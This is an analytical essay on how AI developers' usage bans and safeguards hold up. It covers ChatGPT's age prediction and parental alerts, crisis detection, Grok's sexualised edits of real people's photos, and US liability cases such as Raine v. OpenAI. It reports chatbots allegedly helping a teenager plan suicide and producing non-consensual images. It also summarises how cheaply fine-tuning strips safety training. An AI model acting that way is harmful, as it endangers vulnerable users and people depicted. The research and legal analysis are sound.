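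The same problem is more serious with AI companions. Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, found that about one in three teenagers had used them for social interaction and relationships, including emotional support and romantic conversation. In a presentation on these products, Robb notes that Character.AI, the most popular companion service among teenagers, banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, after lawsuits alleging links to teenage suicides. Removing the feature is much stricter than requiring permission, but the company still has to know which users are minors.

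### How accurate is age prediction?

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as conversation topics, the times of day the person is active, how long the account has existed and the user's stated age. If the model flags the account, ChatGPT adds protections for teenagers. An adult flagged by mistake can remove these protections by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that verifies ages.

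So the people with a reason to prove their age are mostly adults who want restrictions lifted. A 15-year-old who registers as 25 may never face the check if the model doesn't flag them. The system also screens for users under 18, so it does more to determine which protections apply than to enforce the minimum age of 13.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), and its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, give no error rate. The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The system reportedly misclassified about 12% of minors as adults at times. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would mean about 12 million minors treated as adults. OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the rate may since have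 fallen.

It also matters whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their real age. Suppose 80 of every 100 teenagers give their real age and the system treats all 80 as minors. If it misses 12 of the 20 who lied, its overall error rate is 12%, but it fails for 60% of the teenagers it was built to catch. An auditor would need the 60% figure, because asking for a date of birth already identifies the honest ones.

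Tests of the current product suggest that the second figure could be high. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to its teen version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test can't provide an error rate, because it covered few accounts and the testers may have behaved unlike real children in other ways. Still, a user saying they are 13 is about as clear a signal of age as a conversation can contain.

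The system can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have complained about being stuck in teen mode. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is unsure of someone's age, so some of these mistakes are expected. Even a low error rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users a week and wrongly flags 2% of them (an invented rate), 18 million adults would have to choose between a restricted product and handing over a selfie or an identity document. Flagging accounts more readily would catch more minors but also restrict more adults, so both error rates are needed to judge the system.

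OpenAI did hold back one product that depended heavily on telling minors from adults. It had planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from early 2026, but postponed the launch indefinitely in March. The company said it wanted to work on other products first, and also cited internal concerns and technical challenges. Its wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to get round the protections.

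### Do parental controls work?

If ChatGPT correctly identifies a user as a teenager, they get ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. Some of its protections apply automatically. Others require a parent to link their account to the teenager's. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in "limited high-risk situations" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

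The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with a set of prompts in July and early August, then repeated them after the launch on the same kinds of accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but ChatGPT sent parents no alerts. It sent alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, although it refused explicit sexual role-play.

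OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company said that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a week would settle most of this dispute. If OpenAI is right about the delay, parents still need to know about it, because a worried parent may link the accounts on the evening an alert is most needed.

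There are good reasons to send few alerts. A teenager who expects ChatGPT to report every sad remark may stop confiding in it and not confide in anyone else instead, and a parent who receives many false alarms may stop reading them. But a parent who knows that alerts exist may assume that no alert means the teenager is fine. The institute worries about this false confidence, which could leave a family worse off than if it had never relied on the alerts.

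Some of the controls depend on the teenager's cooperation. Parents can set "Study Hours", during which new chats start in a mode that gives hints instead of answers, but the testers could leave this mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from the message box. OpenAI reports that after nearly half of its reminders to take a break, teenagers either took one or ended the conversation within five minutes. Many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway, so the figure is weak evidence that the reminders work unless OpenAI compares it with similar conversations without a reminder.

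The institute receives money from AI companies, including makers of some products it evaluates, and says it has full editorial independence. Its findings are consistent with the wider research. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that, for most of the risks, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often by measuring technical performance rather than whether the countermeasures reduced harm to young people. A safety alert system could do well on such a test by classifying messages correctly, even if no parent saw its alerts in time.

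### Users in crisis

OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. If the share of users has not changed since 2025, at least 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

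Many of these conversations break no rule, since telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is different from asking it for help to act on them. The estimate also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Any product with a billion users will have some who are in crisis, and talking may help them. But a ban can contribute little to safety here. Even if every one of those 1.5 million conversations broke the rule, 99.85% of weekly users would still be complying with it. That would be an excellent compliance rate for almost any other condition of use, but here nearly all of the danger falls on the remaining 0.15%. Someone thinking of ending their life is also unlikely to be deterred by losing their account.

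Such conversations are easy to foresee from ordinary use. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of the American teenagers surveyed had received emotional support from chatbots. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children turn to chatbots for help with homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. The surveys probably worded their questions differently, and a child who asks how to calm down before an exam may not call the reply emotional support.

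Besides the ban, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to crisis lines. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work OpenAI described in October 2025. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standard became 65% less common in real use.

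Neither result measures the risk in typical use. OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the 9% failure rate should overstate failures in everyday use. The 65% is a relative reduction from a starting rate that OpenAI did not state. It could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million people a week each received one response, the first would leave 52,500 inadequate responses a week and the second 5,250. Clinicians also agreed on whether a response was good in only 71% to 77% of cases.

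Detecting a crisis is difficult because crises are rare. If a detector caught 90% of the 1.5 million people with explicit signs and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1.35 million people in crisis and about 10 million who are not, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Having staff review every flag would require an enormous workforce, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

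In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI (*Raine v. OpenAI*), and several states have since subpoenaed the company over possible harm to users, as reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Whatever the courts decide about responsibility, an auditor should treat crisis conversations as part of ChatGPT's normal use and test how the product handles them.

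### Grok and the people who meant to break the rules

Many of the people who used Grok to undress women in photographs were trying to defeat a safeguard, which people in crisis usually aren't. In late December 2025, X, the social network where Grok answers users' posts, made it easy to edit posted pictures with Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok often posted the results publicly.

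The acceptable use policy of xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, already banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. But a picture of a stranger in a bikini, made to humiliate her, is not clearly pornographic, so some of the abuse may have complied with the policy.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. The group counted people in swimwear and did not examine users' requests, so the total includes an unknown number of images of invented people and of users who edited photos of themselves. The total is therefore not a count of victims or policy breaches. Even if only 1% of the sexualised images showed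 real people who hadn't agreed to them, that would be about 30,000 images.

The company first placed responsibility on users. In early January, Elon Musk and X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Punishing people who do this deliberately is fair, and a product that blocks some abuse still needs rules for the rest. But a suspension comes after the image has spread. Like the couple by the roadside in Florida, the woman in the photograph depends on a stranger following the rules, and she may never have used Grok or agreed to its terms herself.

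On 9 January, X limited image generation and editing in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of users who could make such images and made those users easier to identify, but it did not block the images. Free users could still edit pictures elsewhere in Grok. On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also announced blocks on generating such images in places where they are illegal.

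Reuters reported in February that, under these limits, Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images, but the separate chatbot still made them. Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok, often telling it that the person had not consented. It returned sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 in a later round. Because the reporters were testing whether the safeguard would fail, these figures are a reasonable measure of what a determined abuser could have expected, but not of the failure rate for ordinary requests.

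The ban on sexualised edits was easier to enforce than an age limit. ChatGPT has to infer a user's age from indirect signs, while Grok received both the photograph and the instruction to undress the person in it. Grok could not verify consent, but it could have refused all such edits of real people, as X later said its public account would. Some users would then have been unable to make harmless jokes about their own holiday photographs. The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" apps.

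### Safeguards that others are supposed to add

A developer that runs its own service can at least change it after a failure, as X did. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release, because anyone can download the model and run it elsewhere. It therefore uses the model card to ask downstream developers to supply the protection. In its 2024 model card for Llama 3.1, Meta says that downstream developers "are expected to deploy system safeguards when building agentic systems". OpenAI similarly warns in its 2025 model card for the open-weight gpt-oss models that some companies will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products.

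Meta's request that downstream developers add filters is reasonable in principle, since a hospital and a games studio need different filters and only they know their users. Meta also publishes a filter, Llama Guard, so developers don't have to build one from scratch. But developers may not install it, and Meta cannot inspect products that run on other people's computers.

Downstream developers, like other participants in an AI supply chain, can generally see and control only the parts they manage, as Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed, and the system looks up her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply based on that classification,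 and her passing complaint becomes a formal report. Every part may have worked as its supplier intended. A hypothetical example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that adding a safeguard is not enough unless somebody tests how it works with the other parts.

Restrictions on use can also disappear from the licence when a developer builds a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the application under a more permissive licence. Later users may see a licence that allows almost anything, although the original terms may still apply to the model inside the application.

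This licence drift does not directly measure danger. Restrictive clauses also cover matters such as commercial use and giving credit, and a developer can carelessly drop a clause without doing anything it forbids, or copy the licence faithfully and ignore it. The drift is stronger evidence against safety claims that depend on everyone further down the chain knowing the rules. If a second handover lost clauses at the same rate, only about 42% of restrictions would survive both. Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype tool that could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, so much of the drift looks fixable, though people could still ignore a corrected licence.

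Safeguards trained into a model are more robust than a licence in one respect, because they remain in the model when someone copies it. But they are cheap to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the model's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1% on two tests with a small amount of further training, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The model kept its general abilities. Llama 2 is an old model, but anyone who holds a model's weights can attempt the same thing.

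Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that further training on ordinary, harmless data made models somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products could therefore remove part of the protection, and would find out only by repeating the safety tests afterwards. Rao and colleagues found that most model cards don't discuss risks at all, so few would prompt the company to repeat those tests.

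The developer of an open-weight model can still make a safety claim that doesn't depend on downstream developers. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, much as a well-resourced attacker might. This version still did not reach the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's own framework. For those two risks, OpenAI based its decision to release on what the model could do with its safeguards removed, so a missing filter or licence clause would not undermine that decision. However, the result depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker. If someone later finds a better training method, OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

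## When does US law hold a developer responsible for use it forbade?

Developers can predict that some people will break their bans, and when somebody is hurt, they may cite the ban in their defence. OpenAI has responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's death partly by saying that he broke its terms of use. In the United States, this defence can defeat a claim, reduce the damages or make almost no difference. The result varies between states, because product liability is mostly state law, and depends on whether the claim concerns the product's design, its warnings or the company's public statements.

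### How misuse enters a product claim

American courts often start from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of state case law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them, but courts have adopted large parts of them.

A course outline from NYU Law sets out the three kinds of product defect in section 2 of the 1998 Restatement (Third). A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that design makes the product not reasonably safe. The test for a warning defect is similar, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design. Complaints about AI products mostly concern design and warnings,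 since the product has usually worked more or less as its developer built it.

The word "foreseeable" greatly affects the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could add a safeguard for $2 million a year. If every user followed the instructions, the safeguard would prevent 10 injuries costing $50,000 each, saving $500,000, and the developer could easily defend leaving it out. If users behave as people usually do, and the safeguard would prevent 200 injuries, it would save $10 million. A court that counts all foreseeable risks will use the $10 million figure. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, and they also consider how a safeguard affects the product's usefulness, but the design test is much closer to typical-use risk than to perfect-use risk.

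Under comment p to the same section, a user's misuse may mean that the product wasn't defective, because nobody could reasonably expect a designer to guard against it. It may also mean that the defect didn't cause the harm, or that the user should bear part of the loss. In one of the comment's illustrations, a student climbs the slats of a chair's back to reach a high shelf, and the top slat breaks. The maker isn't liable, because this use was too unreasonable to design for. A developer that pleads misuse as a complete defence is, in effect, arguing the same about its user's conduct.

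That argument is hard to win in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending. Under the state's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the seller could not reasonably have foreseen it. California also departs from the Restatement (Third) in claimants' favour. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that a design caused the injury can leave it to the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

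Even foreseeable misuse can reduce damages under comparative fault rules, which let a jury divide responsibility between the parties. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury put two thirds of the blame on the driver and still held Tesla liable for its share. In California, a claimant who is 90% at fault can recover the other 10% of the loss. In many other states, a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing, so whether a developer owes millions over an ignored warning could depend on the state.

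### May a seller assume that people obey warnings?

Section 402A of the older Restatement (Second), which dates from 1965, favoured sellers more. Under comment h, a seller isn't liable for injuries from abnormal handling, such as knocking a bottle against a radiator to get the cap off, but it may have to warn people if it has reason to expect danger from a particular use. Comment j adds that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", so a product that is safe when people follow its warning is not defective.

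Comment j would turn almost any conditional safety claim into a legal defence, because it lets the seller assume that every user complies, whatever the real compliance rate is. A chatbot that is safe if people check its answers would count as safe, even if hardly anyone checked them.

Injured people have tried to use the same assumption. The plaintiff in *Potthoff v. Alms*, a case about a death in Colorado, wanted the judge to tell the jury that people are presumed to heed an adequate warning. Such a presumption gives a claimant who received no warning a way to prove that one would have helped. Both sides would then be relying on an assumption that the evidence on terms of service, approval prompts and driver alerts hardly supports.

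Howard Latin, a law professor at Rutgers, disputed that view in *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (1994). He argued that people can fail to follow a warning without being reckless. Some users can't read it, or never see it because somebody else opened the box. Others read it but forget it, get distracted, or misjudge how the risk applies to them. People also meet far more warnings than they could study and remember. Manufacturers can predict all of this, so Latin concluded that even a well-written warning should not excuse a dangerous design when the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer.

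The Restatement (Third) took much the same position four years later. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on dangerous designs with warnings attached, quotes comment l to section 2, which requires a seller to adopt a reasonable safer design instead of a warning if the warning would leave a significant risk. Under the comment, warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". It recognises that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. According to the article, this rule obviously conflicts with comment j.

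But warnings still matter under the newer rule. Under comment l, adequate instructions and warnings are normally enough if no reasonable design would remove the risk. Nobody knows how to build a chatbot that is never wrong, and for errors that no developer could reasonably prevent, "check important information" may be both the best available protection and legally adequate. The developer is in a weaker position if it could have built in the check, as with the software that flags invented legal citations.

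Failure-to-warn claims also have critics on the sellers' side. Twerski and Henderson, the law professors who served as reporters for the Restatement (Third), call failure to warn "a doctrine in distress" because claimants can reach a jury on little more than rhetoric. After an accident, a claimant can easily say that a larger or clearer warning would have prevented it, without having to produce and test that warning. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues partly supports this complaint. Their fuller warnings about health chatbots lowered trust without making people more confident overall about when to rely on one. A court that only ordered stronger warnings might therefore improve safety very little.

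There is also a case for leaving some risks to the buyer. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) points to personal autonomy and to the interest in having cheaper but less safe products on sale. A programmer who switches off approval prompts in an isolated test environment has chosen to accept a risk, and she would lose that choice under a rule that made every developer remove the switch. The argument is weaker for someone who didn't know they had a choice, and it does not cover bystanders.

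### An exploding tyre and a locked trunk

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, a mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, he had seen a prominent warning against this, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. The tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design. In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict in his favour, relying on the new Restatement's rule that a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design.

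The wording of this warning was close to ideal. It named the precise mistake and showed the consequence. The warning was also attached to the product, and the mechanic saw it. Under comment j, that could have been enough for the manufacturer to win. It lost because mixing up two nearly identical sizes is a predictable mistake, and because its competitors had shown that a tyre could tolerate the mistake better.

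*Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984) reached the opposite result. A woman climbed into the trunk of her car intending to end her life, changed her mind, and was trapped for nine days because the lid had no inside release. She sued Ford over the design and the lack of a warning. A federal court in New Mexico ruled for Ford without a trial, holding that Ford could not have foreseen this use of a trunk and had no duty to design for it or warn about it, particularly because she knew the danger and had sought it out.

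The rulings differ partly because of what the manufacturers could have known. Tyre makers knew that people mismatched tyres and rims, while Ford apparently had little reason to think about people inside trunks. What a manufacturer can foresee may change, however. After several children died in car trunks in the summer of 1998, federal regulators required new cars built from September 2001 to have a release inside the trunk. A manufacturer that left one out today could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect someone to be trapped.

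OpenAI would probably like a court to treat suicide as the court in *Daniell* did, as a deliberate act for which the product's designer isn't responsible. But the comparison is weaker for a chatbot because, unlike the car trunk in that case, it converses with the person using it. The comparison also weakens as a company learns more about how people use its product, and OpenAI already knows a good deal about this.

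### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the chatbot became their son's closest confidant, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods and helped him plan his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It argued that, if the death could be said to have any cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). OpenAI said its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and cited a clause under which users agree not to rely on output as their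 only source of truth. It also said Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*).

The company also disputed that ChatGPT had caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* reports its statement that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that people around him had ignored his pleas for help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats.

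Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" in a statement that Claims Journal quotes. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Davies reports that he also complained that OpenAI had ignored the family's evidence, including evidence that the company rushed its GPT-4o model to market and twice changed its rules on conversations about self-harm.

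These are all claims by the two sides, not court findings, but they are detailed enough to compare with the doctrine, starting with whether the use was foreseeable.

Banning a use makes it harder for a company to argue that the use was unforeseeable, because the company must have thought of it to forbid it. The Raines make a similar argument from OpenAI's published instructions for its models. They allege that five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule of refusing to discuss self-harm with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood". If that is right, OpenAI expected such conversations and had written guidance for them a year before Adam died. The company's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning is weaker evidence that it foresaw these conversations, because the estimate dates from after his death.

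OpenAI may also have had warning about this user. The original complaint alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If true, this would make it hard to say that the company had no way of knowing, as would Tesla's record of one driver's "strike outs" in its case. But an automated flag doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI read the messages, and a jury would have to decide how much the company should have done in response.

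The conditions that OpenAI cites are not equally relevant to Adam's death. The lack of parental consent may have made little difference, because the later conversations could have been identical if a parent had agreed to the terms when Adam wanted help with geometry. OpenAI can reply that a parent who had been asked might have watched him more closely, but that supports asking the parent more than it supports blaming the child. The clause against relying on ChatGPT as a sole source of truth is even less relevant, since the Raines' main complaint isn't that ChatGPT gave Adam false information.

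The alleged bypassing of safeguards is more relevant. A jury may reasonably decide that the developer did enough if a user needed great effort to defeat a robust safeguard, but if a distressed teenager can get past it by rephrasing a request, the ease of the bypass becomes part of the design claim. The full transcripts, which OpenAI gave the court under seal, should make it possible to establish how much effort Adam needed.

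The terms give OpenAI little protection as a contract. Under comment m to section 402A, a seller's disclaimer does not affect a consumer's strict liability claim, and in California a person under 18 can generally cancel a contract. The jury could still treat a breach of the terms as evidence of how Adam behaved. It would judge him by what a reasonably careful person of his age, intelligence and experience would do. A 16-year-old in a mental health crisis is unlikely to bear as much blame under that standard as the driver in *Benavides*.

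Either side can use the figure of more than 100 referrals to help. It suggests that ChatGPT recognised the danger and repeatedly did what a crisis service would want, but also that it recognised the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. To interpret the figure, a court would need to know how many of Adam's messages called for a referral and how ChatGPT replied to the rest. A hundred good replies would be reassuring if 110 messages had called for one, but not if 1,000 had. According to the amended complaint, Adam was sending more than 300 chats a day by April.

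As a safer design, the Raines can point to the outright refusal that OpenAI allegedly used until May 2024. This helps them show that the alternative was feasible, as the competitors' tyres helped the mechanic in Texas. Whether refusal is safer is less clear. A teenager who gets "I can't answer that" may turn to a parent, or may conclude that nobody will listen. A better-designed chatbot might keep talking about how the person feels, refuse anything that helps with a plan, and bring in another person once the danger is clear. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents, although outside testers found them unreliable.

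These later changes matter more under California law. Claimants generally cannot use a company's later improvements to prove negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they have been able to use them in strict liability claims. A company that finds and fixes a weakness may therefore be supplying evidence against itself. The court thought this risk was unlikely to stop a mass producer from fixing a defect, because leaving it in place would invite many more lawsuits.

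Causation may be OpenAI's best hope of a complete defence, and it could decide the case even if a jury thought the misuse entirely foreseeable. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court made an exception for cases where the negligence caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Adam's history, if it is as OpenAI describes, would help the company argue that ChatGPT did not cause his condition. The family can answer that a product may worsen an existing illness, and that the safeguards that allegedly failed were meant to prevent suicide.

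### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. In its filings in California, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, which would require them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The article also compares earlier rulings on similar technology.

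| Case | Ruling on the product question |
|---|---|
| *Jacobs v. Meta*, California state court, 2023 | Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, is more like a service |
| Social media addiction cases, federal court in California, 2023 | The court examined individual features instead of labelling whole platforms |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida, 2025 | The Character.AI app is a product for claims about its design features |

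*Garcia* is the closest case to *Raine*. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in it, and not from "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). She also found that the mother had adequately alleged negligence. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that such rulings decide whether a complaint can proceed and don't establish that the alleged facts are true.

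A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its expression. An age check or a memory of past conversations is clearly part of the design. A sentence that encourages a user's despair looks more like expression, but the Raines say it resulted from training the model to agree with people. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how little anyone understands about why a model chooses particular words. That could make it harder for a claimant to identify a faulty part and propose a better one. It is less difficult for choices that people at OpenAI made and wrote down, such as the instruction on self-harm.

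The cases could continue as negligence claims even if the product argument failed. In the California litigation over social media, the court ruled that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Foreseeable misuse still matters in negligence because reasonable care includes taking account of what people are likely to do.

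Some AI companies will probably also invoke Section 230, according to National Law Review. This federal law protects online services from claims over content that other people supply. It fits a social network better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers are not simply another user's posts. In *Garcia*, Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, but the judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech.

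The California cases against OpenAI now proceed together as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated the first 12 in February. OpenAI supported coordination, while the lead plaintiff in *Raine* opposed it. The lawyers who asked for it expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, so a ruling on misuse in one could affect many others. The facts will still differ, because some users were adults, for whom parental consent is irrelevant.

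By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His father told the newspaper that the family had not worried about ChatGPT and had felt he was "totally safe". If the allegations in that case are true, OpenAI will find it harder still to call the use unforeseeable, because *Raine* had been public for months when Habib died.

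### Medical advice and harm to other people

Two further suits, both in California state courts, concern medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

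OpenAI can cite the line on diagnosis and treatment in its service terms. But it has its own health service, so it could hardly claim that it didn't expect people to ask ChatGPT about their medicines. The harder questions are whether the person could get a doctor's advice, whether a warning appeared with the answer or only in the terms, and whether ChatGPT could reasonably have declined to draw up the withdrawal schedule. Under comment l, the family would have the stronger case if a simple rule against planning withdrawal from anti-seizure drugs would have prevented the mistake, and OpenAI would if no reasonable design could have prevented it.

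The user's own fault may also matter more in these cases than in *Raine*. An adult who stops taking a medicine without asking the prescribing doctor has ignored a risk many people know about. A jury could hold OpenAI responsible and still heavily reduce the damages.

Comparative fault protects a developer less when the injured person wasn't the user. In a suit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The victims had broken no terms of use, so the dispute is about what OpenAI could foresee and whom it had a duty to protect. Courts are usually reluctant to hold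 one party liable for another's crime, and Rinkerman lists the duty to identify likely misuse among the main unsettled issues.

OpenAI's argument is stronger here than in *Raine* if the gunman's questions looked ordinary. Someone who asks when a student cafeteria is busy may only want to find a seat. A duty to report every question that could precede a crime would produce a huge number of false alarms and seriously harm privacy. The argument would be much weaker if he had described his plan.

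### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win a case in Georgia in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. The chatbot wrongly described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which means harming someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

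She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts. OpenAI's terms and the ChatGPT interface warned that answers could be wrong. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and that the case came after its training data ended. Riehl had seen it produce false information before, and he had the real complaint. He found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

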